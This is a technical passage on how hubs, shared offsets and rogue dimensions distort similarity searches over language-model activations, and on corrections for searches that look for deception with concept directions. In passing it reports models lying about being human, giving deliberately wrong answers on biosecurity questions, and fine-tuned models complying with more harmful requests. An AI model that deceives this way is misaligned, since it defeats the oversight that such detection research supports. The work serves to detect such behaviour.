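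When Pythia's top prediction on Pile10k was a hub, it was right 39% of the time, compared with 28% for other tokens. Hub predictions were more accurate in all five models and on all three datasets. A high k-occurrence therefore isn't necessarily an error, and removing these hubs would remove many correct predictions. This doesn't mean that hubs make a model more accurate, because common words are easier to predict anyway.

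### Harmful hubs among texts and tokens

Nielsen and colleagues also compared contexts with other contexts, and vocabulary tokens with other tokens. A researcher might make these comparisons, although the model itself doesn't. The results below use contexts from Pile10k and normalised Euclidean distance, which ranks items the same way as cosine similarity.

| Model | Hubs among contexts | k-occurrence of the worst | Hubs among tokens | k-occurrence of the worst |
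|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 156 | 455 | 213 | 480 |
| OLMo-7B | 41 | 220 | 2 | 153 |
| OPT-6.7B | 180 | 707 | 131 | 17,868 |
| Mistral-7B | 201 | 596 | 42 | 5,908 |
| Llama-3-8B | 34 | 164 | 157 | 9,633 |

Llama-3-8B has the mildest hubs among contexts and some of the worst among tokens. Its worst context appears in 164 of 50,000 neighbour lists (0.3%), while its worst token appears in 9,633 of about 128,000 (7.5%). OLMo has only two hubs in its vocabulary. So a researcher can't infer how serious the problem will be from a model's name, or even from another measurement on the same model.

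Among contexts, hubs fill between 0.8% (Llama) and 6.1% (Mistral) of all places in the nearest-neighbor lists. Among Llama's tokens, they fill about 23%. These shares come from multiplying the number of hubs by their average k-occurrence.

The hubs among tokens are mostly junk. OPT's include its padding marker and a placeholder called "madeupword0000", and Llama's include punctuation followed by line breaks. The hubs' k-occurrence doesn't rise with their frequency. If someone interprets a vector by listing the tokens closest to it, the list may contain junk that would appear for many other vectors too.

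Concentration of distances can't fully explain these hubs. In OLMo, Mistral and Llama, the distances between tokens go down to zero, yet each model has between 92 and 182 hubs under Euclidean distance. In *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, Quemy (2026) found another cause in newer models, which is that some of the vectors representing tokens at the model's input are unusually short. Two vectors of length 1 at a right angle are 1.41 apart, but a vector near the origin is only about 1 away from both. In Qwen 3.8-27B, the shortest tenth of the vectors include the nearest neighbour of 99.7% of the rest.

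Normalising the vectors to length 1 should remove this kind of hub. Quemy found that it mostly did, judging by estimates of intrinsic dimension, which hubs inflate. The exception was GLM-4.7, in which 485 vectors with almost no length all point the same way, so after normalising they form a single point. Nielsen and colleagues studied the output vectors instead and found that normalising also helped there, but more in some models than others. The number of hubs fell from 182 to 2 in OLMo, but only from 219 to 213 in Pythia. The k-occurrence of Llama's worst token fell from 75,630 to 9,633, which is still very high.

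Normalising made less difference to the contexts. The number of hubs fell from 404 to 156 in Pythia, but stayed at 41 in OLMo and barely changed in OPT, from 181 to 180. Dropping the normalisation and ranking by the plain dot product worked very badly. In Llama, nine contexts then appeared in almost all of the 50,000 lists.

The evidence that hubs are noise is weaker for contexts than for tokens. Nielsen and colleagues judged whether context hubs were noise by reading examples, such as a citation about packing boxes that came up as a neighbour of a passage about a former communication student in Brazil. The two texts share no topic, but both break off in the middle of a reference or a name, and the activations come from the last layer, where the model is about to predict the next token. Some neighbours that look unrelated may therefore have similar next-token predictions.

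The number of hubs changes across Pythia's saved training checkpoints, although its activations have the same number of dimensions throughout, so dimensionality alone doesn't determine whether hubs appear. Under normalised distance, there were no hubs among the Pile10k contexts after 512 training steps, 71 after 4,000, 183 after 16,000 and 156 in the finished model. Among tokens, there were still none after 16,000 steps, but 213 in the finished model.

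The study reports a skewness of 70.69 for Mistral's contexts under normalised distance on all three datasets. This is exactly the value that results when ten contexts fill every list, which happened with Mistral under the dot product but not under normalised distance. The figure is probably in the wrong row, so the hub counts are more reliable.

### One deception query or thousands

A single query can't reveal a hub, because every candidate then has a k-occurrence of 0 or 1. In *HypRAG*, the text-embedding model GTE retrieved passages on picture quality and antenna connections for a question about a Samsung television's voice assistant. A reader could tell from that list alone that the passages were irrelevant, but Madhu and colleagues had to compare it with other lists to see that GTE returned the same generic passages for every question about the manual.

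Hubs may do little harm to someone who runs a single deception query. If they fill between 0.8% and 6.1% of the places in search results, as they did among the Pile10k contexts, a list of ten texts will contain fewer than one hub on average. In the study by Scherbakov and colleagues, a language model rejected about half of the top texts. Hubs could explain only a small part of those rejections if they were equally common there, but that study searched with concept directions in middle layers, so the rates could be quite different.

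These figures are also averages over many queries, so a particular deception direction could do much worse. For example, if it points partly towards the shared offset, the same central texts could fill many of the top places.

Hubs matter more to a researcher who runs thousands of queries. The same text may come up for hundreds of unrelated concepts, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that it expresses all of them. Two concepts could also seem related because their search results share the same few hubs.

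This suggests checking a query for deception by running many other queries on the same candidates and seeing whether its top results come up there too. Suppose we search 128,000 texts with 1,000 unrelated queries and keep ten texts for each. By chance, a text would appear in 0.08 lists on average, and the probability that at least one text appears in five or more is only about 0.3%. A top result for deception that appears in five of these lists is therefore suspicious.

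This works only if the other queries are unrelated to each other. Scherbakov and colleagues' 1,036 concepts would provide 2,072 lists, one for each side of every concept, but many of the concepts overlap. A story about a kind nurse could rightly appear under warmth, empathy and care, so it would have a high k-occurrence for a good reason, as "the" does in next-token prediction. If the same story also appeared under dishonesty and ambition, we should suspect that the geometry is inflating its count.

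The check can't find deceptive texts that the search missed. If a deceptive text is an anti-hub, it appears in none of the result lists, so the check can't distinguish it from the many texts that are unrelated to any of the queries.

### Directions, features and middle layers

Nielsen and colleagues used only activations from the last token at the last layer, while searches for safety-relevant concepts often use middle layers. No one seems to have published hub counts for concept directions, sparse autoencoder features or activations from middle layers, so the worry that hubs distort these searches is untested.

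Some studies report how close the nearest neighbours are, but this doesn't show whether a few items are neighbours of many others. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) looked at feature directions from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The nearest neighbours were closer than they would be among random directions, and in some autoencoders between 10 and 100 features had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97. These features could be pairs of near-duplicates, or a group that all have the same neighbour, which would be a hub. We can't distinguish these cases from the cosines alone.

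Scherbakov and colleagues list the closest neighbours of the direction for warmth versus coldness, which include emotional availability versus withdrawal at a cosine similarity of 0.887. To check that such neighbours weren't just noisy copies of one direction, they split each concept's stories in half and built a direction from each half. The close neighbours remained distinguishable, but this doesn't show whether some directions are close neighbours of unusually many others.

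The geometry gives some reason to expect only mild hubs among concept directions. The shared offset mostly cancels out of them, and the 1,036 directions from Qwen3-8B vary as if spread over only about ten dimensions. In simulations by Radovanović and colleagues, even 20 dimensions gave a skewness of only about 2. Raw activations from middle layers are more worrying because they often have a large shared offset. Checking the concept directions for hubs would be easy, since an ordinary laptop can compare all of the roughly 536,000 pairs in seconds.

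## Choosing a correction

There are two kinds of correction for a distorted similarity search. One shifts or rescales the whole activation space before any comparison, mainly to correct for shared offsets and rogue dimensions. The other leaves the vectors unchanged and lowers the scores of candidates that are close to every query, to correct for hubs. Both can also remove part of the concept the researcher is looking for.

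### Subtracting the mean

Centring replaces each activation x with x − μ, where μ is the mean activation over a set of reference texts. *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) applies centring to UniAR, a model that generates both text and images. Two random activations from the model's middle layers had a cosine similarity of about 0.75 if they came from the same medium, and 0.65 if one came from text and the other from an image.

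Estimating the mean takes little data. If activations typically lie a distance s from the mean, an average over n independent texts is off by about s/√n, which is 5% of s for 400 texts. Choosing which texts to average is harder. If they are all deceptive, subtracting their mean moves deceptive texts close to the origin, where small random differences strongly affect angles and therefore cosines.

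Subtracting a single mean also doesn't centre each group in a collection made up of separate groups. In UniAR, the average happy image was over ten times as far from the average happy sentence as from the average sad image. Subtracting one overall mean doesn't narrow that gap between images and sentences. A collection that mixes fiction, code and chat could have the same problem. Subtracting a separate mean for each type of text would close the gap, but it would also erase any real difference in how much deception each type contains.

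A difference-of-means direction needs no centring because μ cancels. If μ₊ is the mean on deceptive texts and μ₋ is the mean on honest ones, then (μ₊ − μ) − (μ₋ − μ) = μ₊ − μ₋. Subtracting μ from the direction itself would be a mistake because it would reintroduce the offset. For example, if μ = (10, 0), the direction (0, 3) would become (−10, 3), which points mostly opposite to the offset.

The texts don't need centring either if the search ranks them by their dot product with a direction v. Since v·(x − μ) = v·x − v·μ, centring shifts every text's score by the same amount and the order stays the same. Centring matters under cosine similarity because it changes the lengths of the activations, which cosine similarity divides by.

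### The noise that a difference of means keeps

Subtracting one average from another removes whatever is constant across texts, but a coordinate that varies a lot adds random error to the difference. If its standard deviation is σ and each average covers n independent texts, that error is about σ√(2/n).

Suppose a rogue dimension has a standard deviation of 50, and the true deception direction has length 5 and lies entirely in other coordinates. Ignoring noise elsewhere, we get:

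| Texts on each side | Typical error in the rogue dimension | Cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.7 | 0.99 |

With 100 texts on each side, noise contributes more to the direction's length than deception does. The directions for two unrelated concepts with errors of this size would have a cosine similarity of 0.67 if their errors had the same sign and −0.67 if the signs were opposite.

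Contrastive data has a statistical advantage, separate from meaning, because the noise partly cancels within each matched pair. If the rogue dimension's values have a correlation of 0.9 between the two texts of a pair, 100 pairs reduce its noise as much as 1,000 unmatched texts on each side.

### Giving every coordinate the same variance

Standardising goes one step further than centring and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation:

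zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

For a difference-of-means direction, only the division applies. In the example above, dividing the rogue dimension by 50 reduces the error from 7.1 to 0.14. If the other coordinates have a standard deviation of 1, the cosine with the true direction rises from 0.58 to above 0.99, even with 100 texts on each side.

Timkey and van Schijndel compared several corrections by how well the resulting word similarities agreed with human ratings. They used 4,577 word pairs from four datasets and averaged each word's activations over 200 to 500 sentences. Standardising worked best and improved agreement in almost every layer, except the early layers of BERT. Centring alone also helped in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where a few coordinates have unusually high variance.

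Correction also changed which layers looked useful. Earlier studies had found that the last layers represented word meaning poorly, but after correction, similarity scores from those layers matched human ratings about as well as scores from the middle layers, and sometimes better. A researcher who picks a layer by its raw cosine scores may therefore be picking the one that rogue dimensions distort least.

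Standardising needs only a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate. With 600 independent activations and normally distributed values, the standard deviations would be off by about 3%. Massive activations make the estimates less stable, since a few tokens can account for most of a coordinate's variance.

The correction assumes that a coordinate's variance is unrelated to its importance. If a high-variance coordinate encodes the concept, standardising weakens the signal and amplifies coordinates that are mostly noise. Standardising also works only along the coordinate axes. If most of the variance lies along a direction spread across thousands of coordinates, no single coordinate has unusually high variance, and dividing each by its standard deviation does little.

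Another option, which needs no reference texts, is to replace the numbers in each vector with their ranks, from smallest to largest, so that a value of 2,000 counts only as the highest rank. Timkey and van Schijndel found that this improved agreement with human ratings in every layer of all four models, though often by less than standardising did.

### Removing components found on neutral text

Principal components are the directions along which a set of activations varies most, in decreasing order. In 2018, Mu and Viswanath proposed a correction called all-but-the-top, which subtracts the mean and then removes the first D components u₁, …, u_D:

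x′ = (x − μ) − Σᵢ (uᵢ·(x − μ)) uᵢ

"All-but-the-Top" suggests setting D, the number of top principal components to remove, to about a hundredth of the number of dimensions, or 41 at 4,096 dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel removed 7 components from 768-dimensional activations. This usually improved agreement with human ratings, but agreement remained poor in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Removing only one component worked better in RoBERTa, and no choice of D helped much in GPT-2's final layer.

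Unlike standardising, this correction removes the chosen directions completely. If half of the texts used to compute the components are deceptive, one of the top components could represent deception. Computing the components on text that lacks the concept reduces this risk.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic took this approach in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), a study of emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *When Emotion Descriptors Fail*, a post on the forum LessWrong, they used neutral text to find components unrelated to emotion and removed these from the directions.

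*Gemotions*, a replication on Google's Gemma 4 31B, averages the activations for each of 171 emotions and subtracts the average over all emotions. It then computes principal components on neutral dialogue and removes the top ones that together explain 50% of the variance. The aim is to remove syntax, topic and style.

Subtracting the average over all emotions could make unrelated directions look opposed. If K directions are unrelated and equally long, each pair has a cosine of about −1/(K − 1) after the subtraction. This is negligible for 171 emotions, but with five concepts it is −0.25.

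For deception, neutral text would be honest text that varies in topic, format and length. The correction may still remove some of the concept, because honest dialogue also varies in things like evasiveness and politeness. We can measure how much of the direction is removed by comparing its squared length before and after the correction. Removing 50 of Gemma's 5,376 dimensions would reduce the squared length of a random direction by about 1% on average. If a deception direction loses 60%, either it consisted mostly of style or the correction has removed much of the concept. Testing the original and corrected directions on new labelled texts would show which explanation is more likely.

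### Whitening with fewer activations than dimensions

Whitening equalises the variance in every direction, including diagonals. It uses the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair varies together:

x′ = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

After whitening, the cosine similarity between two directions a and b is

aᵀΣ⁻¹b / (√(aᵀΣ⁻¹a) √(bᵀΣ⁻¹b))

Multiplying by the inverse covariance matrix divides each principal component's contribution by its variance. This correction has a good theoretical case in text search. If the activations for honest and deceptive texts are both normally distributed with the same within-group covariance Σ, the best possible classifier scores each text by vᵀΣ⁻¹x, where v is the difference between the group means and x is the text's activation vector. However, Σ is difficult to estimate.

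*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on maths, code and other reasoning problems. Although this data contained nothing harmful, the models then complied with more harmful requests. To explain this, they built a reasoning direction from correct and incorrect solutions and a safety direction from refusals and compliant answers. The whitened cosine between the two directions was negative from layer 10 of 36 onwards in the smaller model and from layer 4 of 28 onwards in the larger one. The researchers concluded that improving a model's reasoning pushes its activations away from refusal.

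The covariance matrix at each layer was estimated from 600 activations, one for each of 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. Each activation has 2,048 coordinates in the smaller model and 3,584 in the larger one, so each matrix has about 2.1 million or 6.4 million distinct entries, respectively. But the 600 activations contain only 1.2 million numbers in the smaller model and 2.2 million in the larger one.

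Six hundred activations can differ from their mean in at most 599 independent directions. The measured variance is exactly zero in the remaining 1,449 directions of the smaller model and 2,985 of the larger one. Whitening divides each direction's contribution by its variance, so Zhu and colleagues avoided dividing by zero by adding a ridge, a constant of 0.001, to the variance in every direction. Whitening then multiplies the contribution of each zero-variance direction by 1,000, and that of a direction with a measured variance of 1 by about 1.

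To see what this can do, suppose that two concept directions agree in a measured direction with a variance of 1, where both have a component of 0.9. In an unmeasured direction, their components are 0.436 and −0.436. Their ordinary cosine is 0.62, but the whitened cosine depends on the ridge:

| Ridge | Whitened cosine |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.99 |
| 0.1 | −0.44 |
| 1 | 0.36 |

Every row uses the same data, and the ridge alone determines whether the two concepts look opposed or related. With a small ridge, the result is close to an ordinary cosine restricted to the directions in which the 600 prompts do not differ. Large parts of the reasoning and safety directions could lie in that subspace, because they come from solutions and replies rather than from these prompts.

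Zhu and colleagues note that the largest variance stays below 400,000 times the smallest, which ensures numerical stability. But the ridge sets the smallest variance to 0.001, so this shows only that the largest is below about 400, not that the estimated variances are accurate.

Another problem is that half of the prompts are harmful, so the difference between harmful and harmless prompts counts as variance, and whitening gives it less weight. If the safety direction partly follows this difference, whitening weakens the contrast that the study is about.

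The negative cosines could still reflect a real relation. Their average size is 0.13 in the smaller model and 0.22 in the larger one, where the most extreme value is −0.75. But the agreement between layers is weaker evidence than it looks, because each layer's activation contains the previous one. Repeating the calculation with several ridge values and a much larger sample would be a better test.

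The number of activations needed depends on how accurate the variances need to be. If the true variance is 1 in every direction and there are as many independent activations as dimensions, the measured variances range from about 0 to 4. With ten times as many activations as dimensions, they still range from about 0.47 to 1.73. For 3,584 dimensions, that means 35,840 activations. Models produce one for every token, so that many are easy to collect, but activations from the same text count for less because they aren't independent.

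The safety fix in the same study doesn't depend on whitening. During training, Zhu and colleagues penalised any movement along the unwhitened safety direction. The share of harmful requests that the fine-tuned models fulfilled fell from 20.3% to 10.0% in the smaller model, and from 25.3% to 11.3% in the larger one. These drops are better evidence than the whitened cosine that the safety direction matters.

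### An inner product based on the vocabulary

Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed a different matrix for whitening in 2024. Their causal inner product takes Σ from the unembedding vectors, the vectors that a model compares with its final activation to score each possible next token:

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀΣ⁻¹b

The idea is that concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its grammatical gender, should have directions at right angles. A vocabulary often has more than 100,000 tokens, so there are far more vectors than dimensions, and the ridge matters much less. But these vectors describe the model's output, and we may learn little from them about how activations vary in a middle layer.

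In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested whether this geometry helps transfer concept directions between languages. They whitened the directions in each language, rotated one space to fit the other, and measured the cosine between the transferred direction and the one extracted in the target language. The tests covered 17 models, four language pairs and 27 word-level concepts, such as male versus female and singular versus plural.

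The real matrix did no better than a randomised control, which kept the variances in Σ but assigned them to random directions. If the causal geometry mattered, the real matrix should have done better. The real matrix beat plain rotation without whitening in 50.3% of cases, and the randomised one did so in 51.0% (p = 0.95). The average gain in cosine was about 0.001 for both.

Acharya and colleagues conclude that any benefit comes from dampening high-variance directions, whichever ones they are. The win rates are so close to 50% that there is hardly any benefit. The result shows why a whitening method needs to be compared with a control that has the same variances in random directions. It doesn't refute the claim that independent concepts are at right angles under this inner product, which is a different question.

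The study also found that concept directions tend to avoid the directions in which unembedding vectors vary most. Whitening would amplify such concepts, and removing the top components would take little away from them. Concept directions lay further into the low-variance part of the space than random directions did in 14 of the 17 models, but not in the two Llama 3.2 models or OLMoE. The concepts tested were simple, and Acharya and colleagues leave open whether honesty would behave the same way.

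### Discounting candidates that are close to everything

Corrections to the ranking compare each candidate text's score with the scores it usually gets. A cosine of 0.60 is weaker evidence of a match for a text that scores 0.55 with most queries than for one that usually scores 0.30. The methods differ in how they measure a text's usual score.

| Method | Score for query q and candidate t |
|---|---|
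| Local scaling | exp(−d(q, t)² / (σ_q σ_t)), where σ is an item's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour |
| Mutual proximity | Share of items that are further from both q and t than q and t are from each other |
| Cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS) | 2cos(q, t) − r(q) − r(t), where r is the mean cosine with the k nearest items on the other side |
| Inverted softmax | cos(q, t) − τ log Σ_b exp(cos(b, t) / τ), summed over all queries b |
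| Sinkhorn normalisation | cos(q, t) + h(t), with h chosen so that all candidates have the same total probability, and all queries do too |

CSLS, which Conneau and colleagues introduced for word translation in 2018, is the easiest to work through. Suppose a hub has a cosine of 0.60 with the query and a mean cosine of 0.55 with its nearest queries in a query bank, a set of reference queries. A more specific candidate has a cosine of 0.55 with the query but a mean of only 0.30 with its nearest queries in the bank. Leaving out r(q), the scores are:

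- hub: 2 × 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.65
- specific candidate: 2 × 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.80

The specific candidate now ranks first. The hub would need a cosine above 0.675 with the query to stay first. The term r(q) is the same for both candidates, so it can't change their order for a single query. It matters only for comparing scores between queries.

Local scaling makes a similar correction to distances. A hub has close neighbours on all sides, so its σ is small, which makes its scaled distances large. For example, a query with σ = 1 might have a hub at a distance of 0.90 with σ = 0.70 and a specific text at 0.95 with σ = 0.90. Dividing each squared distance by the product of the two σ values gives 1.16 for the hub and 1.00 for the specific text, so the specific text ranks first.

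Mutual proximity measures whether two items are each close to the other, compared with the rest of the items. For example, a hub may be closer to the query than 99% of items are, while the query is closer to the hub than only 60% of items are. If we treat these percentages as independent probabilities, the hub scores 0.99 × 0.60 = 0.59. A specific text with percentages of 98% and 97% scores 0.95.

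Inverted softmax compares a candidate's score for one query with its scores for all queries. The temperature τ determines how much weight the lower scores get. At τ = 0.02, a query whose cosine is 0.05 below the highest gets 8% of the top query's weight, so the correction depends mostly on the few closest queries. Querybank normalisation applies the same formula with a fixed query bank when the other real queries aren't available.

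Sinkhorn normalisation alternately rescales queries and candidates until total probability is equal across queries and equal across candidates. It can use the real queries or a bank.

### How much these methods help

According to the software library *scikit-hubness*, a 2019 survey by Feldbauer and Flexer found mutual proximity, local scaling and DisSim Local to be the most successful corrections. The exact versions of these methods compare all pairs of items, which is easy for a thousand concept directions but takes about 8 billion comparisons for 128,000 texts. For large collections, the library has approximate versions whose computation grows in proportion to the number of items.

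The best evidence for text embeddings comes from *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, by Nielsen and Hansen. They classified texts by the labels of their nearest neighbours, before and after correction. Their best method first gives every coordinate a normal distribution while preserving the order of its values. It then scales each vector to length 1 and applies mutual proximity.

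| Four pretrained embedding models | Skewness before | Skewness after | Change in classification errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (forum posts) | 6.6 to 11.5 | 1.9 to 2.1 | 7 to 9% fewer |
| AG News (news articles) | 1.8 to 1.9 | 1.5 to 1.6 | No reliable change |

The benefit depended on how severe the hubs were before correction. In the 540 models that Nielsen and Hansen trained, the combined method reduced errors whenever the original skewness was above 3, but sometimes increased them when it was lower. The gains may not come only from removing hubs, because the first step also reduces the influence of rogue dimensions.

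The 20 Newsgroups data contained 268 texts that were empty or contained only spaces, and ten of these each appeared in more than 100 neighbour lists. Mutual proximity alone did not fix these ten, although the combined method did. Deleting empty texts before the search would have been simpler.

Larger gains come from searches that match captions with images. In Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, the main measure is how often the correct item ranks first. These are the results for CLIP, a model that embeds text and images in the same space, and for a version of it that works with video:

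| Correction and queries used | Finding images (Flickr30k) | Finding videos (MSR-VTT) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 43.9% |
| Inverted softmax, all test queries | 66.8% | 46.4% |
| Sinkhorn, all test queries | 69.3% | 49.2% |
| Inverted softmax, bank of training queries | 65.1% | 44.8% |
| Sinkhorn, bank of training queries | 66.3% | 44.5% |
| Sinkhorn, banks of training queries and training items | 67.1% | 45.2% |

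Sinkhorn normalisation gains 10.5 points on images and 5.3 on videos when all test queries are available. The gain on videos falls to 0.6 points when it uses a bank of training queries instead. Pan and colleagues attribute this drop to a mismatch between the training and test queries. Banks from other datasets did much worse than banks from the same dataset.

These figures also show why reducing hubs shouldn't be the goal in itself. A correction can make every candidate come up equally often and still match candidates with the wrong queries. When Pan and colleagues tried banks from different datasets, they found no strong correlation between skewness and how often the right item came first.

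A less invasive option is to flag hubs without changing the ranking. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, score each document by the share of 5,571 reference queries for which it would enter the top ten. They set the threshold so that about 1% of ordinary documents would exceed it. The method flagged 86% of natural hubs but only about 1% of glossaries and overviews, so it didn't flag texts merely for covering general subjects. The 86% is less impressive because they had defined natural hubs by much the same kind of count. Scoring documents separately for each topic didn't improve detection.

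### The wrong query bank can hide deception

In caption search, it makes sense to give every image the same total probability, because each caption describes a particular image and each image has a few captions. This doesn't hold when searching a collection of chats for deception, where most texts may contain no deception and a few may contain a great deal. Giving every text the same total probability across a bank of deception queries would raise the scores of honest texts and lower those of deceptive ones.

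CSLS can also penalize a text for being relevant, as if it were a hub. Suppose the bank contains many versions of the deception query. A deceptive text has a cosine of 0.60 with the query and a mean cosine of 0.58 with its nearest queries in the bank, so it scores 2 × 0.60 − 0.58 = 0.62. An honest text with a cosine of 0.40 and a mean of 0.15 scores 2 × 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.65 and ranks above it.

A bank for a deception search should therefore cover many concepts but leave out closely related ones such as lying, fraud and manipulation. But the retrieval results suggest that a bank works best when it resembles the real queries. For concept directions, a reasonable compromise is to build the bank from unrelated concepts, using the same kind of stories, the same layer and the same averaging as for the query directions, although nobody knows yet how well this works.

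### Retrieval methods and interpretability practice

Researchers who study a model's internals usually deal with misleading geometry in other ways. They compare texts that differ as little as possible, check their results against random directions, and intervene on the model to see whether its behaviour changes. Zeng and colleagues used all three methods, building each direction from 100 matched pairs, comparing cosines between directions with a random baseline of ±0.03, and adding the directions to the model's activations.

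The cosine similarity between two directions may be a poor guide to how they affect a model's behaviour. One study compared directions for the same concept from text and from images, and tested how well each direction worked for steering in the other medium. Across three models, the rank correlation between cosine similarity and this transfer was only 0.38. In one model, the text and image directions were nearly at right angles for most concepts, yet steering often transferred.

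Contrastive data and retrieval corrections solve different problems. Matched pairs give a cleaner query by removing what the two sides share, but the texts being searched can still contain hubs. A retrieval correction can rank those hubs lower, but it can't be used to check whether the query represents deception or only nervousness.

The safety direction of Zhu and colleagues illustrates this limit. They used the same refusal, which begins "I apologize, but I'm not able to help", for all 520 harmful requests. They acknowledge that the direction may therefore partly represent this wording. Centring, whitening or re-ranking would not separate the wording from the decision to refuse, but varying the refusals might.

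Intervention is also a limited substitute for a good ranking, because it can show that a direction affects behaviour but not whether each of 128,000 texts is in the right place. Retrieval researchers can measure ranking accuracy because they know the correct answers. Interpretability researchers would have to build tests with known answers, for instance by adding texts known to be deceptive to a large collection and counting how many the search finds.

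None of these hub-correction studies includes such a test for deception, refusal or any other safety concept. They cover forum posts, news, images, video, audio and document search. Their gains are a reason to try the methods on activations, but don't show how large the benefit would be.

### Matching the correction to the search

| Search | Correction to the space | Correction to the ranking |
|---|---|---|
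| Texts, by dot product with a difference-of-means direction | No centring; standardise if a few coordinates dominate | Usually none for one query; check the top results against unrelated queries |
| Texts, by cosine with such a direction | Centre the texts, but not the direction; standardise if needed | The same |
| Texts compared with each other | Centre, by type of text if necessary; then standardise | Mutual proximity or local scaling if skewness is high |
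| Concept directions compared with each other | No centring; use enough matched texts; standardise if needed | Mutual proximity or local scaling if a few directions are close to most others |
| Feature labels compared with a text query | Correct the text-embedding model's vectors, not the language model's activations | CSLS or inverted softmax with a bank of other label queries |

Whitening isn't in the table because it needs far more data than standardising. It is worth trying when there are at least ten times as many activations as dimensions, provided the results stay similar across different ridge values. Removing components is most useful when there is a known nuisance variable, such as topic or format, and a set of texts in which that variable changes but the concept doesn't.

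A search needs no correction if deleting the largest coordinates barely changes the scores and no candidate turns up for many unrelated queries. A high cosine between random pairs doesn't by itself justify changing a ranking. Nielsen and Hansen's skewness threshold of 3 is a rough guide for hubs when k is 10, but it comes from text classification and may not carry over to activations.

If the diagnostics show a problem, it is best to estimate the means and variances on separate reference texts and to choose between corrections using labelled examples. Picking the correction with the most convincing top ten would favour whichever method best fits the researcher's expectations. When labels are scarce, researchers can still compare the raw and corrected lists. Texts that rank highly in both don't depend on the choice of correction, and those that appear in only one deserve a closer look.

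## Searching texts with a concept direction

A text search with a concept direction gives each text one score and sorts the texts by it. The searcher has to choose a layer, which tokens to use, how to score each token and how to combine the scores. Each choice can move a deceptive text from the top of the list to the middle, even if the vectors need no correction.

### Choosing layers and tokens

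In the middle layers, an activation reflects the preceding text more than its own token. Scherbakov and colleagues measured this in Qwen3-8B, using words typical of one side of a concept. The correlation between a token's score and its own word fell from 0.36 near the first layer to 0.075 at the output. The correlation with the preceding words was 0.44 at layer 22. A search in the earliest layers is therefore closer to a keyword search.

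From layer 7 onwards, the signal was clearest on punctuation, then on words like "the", and then on content words. Removing punctuation before a search would discard some of the most useful tokens, even though full stops can distort comparisons between raw activations.

The best layer depends on the concept. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) selected layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. They chose layer 12 of 32 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high-stakes situations. But for deception, every layer from 11 to 20 scored at least 0.996 on the training data, so these scores are weak evidence of which layer would work best on other texts.

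The choice of layer can greatly affect how well a detector finds deception. *Beyond Liars' Bench* tested detectors on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. Moving one detector from 20% to 66% of the model's depth raised its AUROC from 0.76 to 0.84 on lies about the model itself, such as claims to be human, but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.31 on deliberately wrong answers to questions about biosecurity and cybersecurity.

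### Combining the token scores

Bajwa and Poesio compared reading the last token with averaging over all relevant tokens. Averaging worked better for high-stakes conversations, where the evidence is spread over the whole exchange. With a difference-of-means direction, averaging reached an AUROC of 0.737, against about 0.69 for the last token. For sycophancy, reading the last token worked better and reached 0.879. The replies in that dataset shared a template and differed mainly in the final words, so averaging diluted the difference.

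A lie can also take up one sentence in the middle of a long text. To find such passages, Scherbakov and colleagues rank texts by their highest-scoring tokens:

text score = q₇₅ + 1.5q₉₀ + 2q₉₅ + 2.5q₉₉

Here q₉₀ is the cosine that 90% of the text's tokens stay below, and likewise for the others. To see the effect, compare a 200-token text that has a cosine of 0.20 on 24 tokens and 0 elsewhere with a text that has 0.05 on every token:

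| Way of combining | Short lie | Mild signal throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Last token (not part of the lie) | 0 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.024 | 0.05 |
| Maximum | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Weighted quantiles | 1.20 | 0.35 |

The average ranks the text with the lie second, while the weighted quantiles and the maximum both rank it first. But the maximum favours long texts. If token scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 10,000 about 3.9.

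Scherbakov and colleagues compute this score at every layer in the middle third of the model and keep the highest. If cosines at one layer tend to be larger than at the others, its scores will determine most of the ranking. Standardising the scores within each layer before taking the maximum would prevent this.

### What cosine leaves out

Cosine similarity divides an activation's extent along the concept direction by the activation's total length, so a text's other content can lower its score. Suppose two activations both extend 5 units along the deception direction, but one has length 50 and the other 100. Their cosines are 0.10 and 0.05. The second scores half as much because it contains more of something else, perhaps a foreign language or a technical subject such as chemistry.

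The dot product keeps the amount, but it is more sensitive to small errors in the direction. Suppose a direction of length 1 has a value of 0.01 in the coordinate that reaches 2,044 on Gemma-2-2B's opening marker. That coordinate then adds about 20 to the marker's score, four times the deception signal in the example. A search by dot product should therefore leave out tokens with such large values.

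With the dot product, averaging the token scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation. With cosine, the results can differ because averaging the scores weights every token equally, while scoring the average activation gives more weight to tokens whose activations have larger norms.

Bajwa and Poesio score difference-of-means directions by dot product, and Scherbakov and colleagues use cosine. Their results come from different texts and tasks, so they don't show which score is better.

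### Comparing scores between concepts

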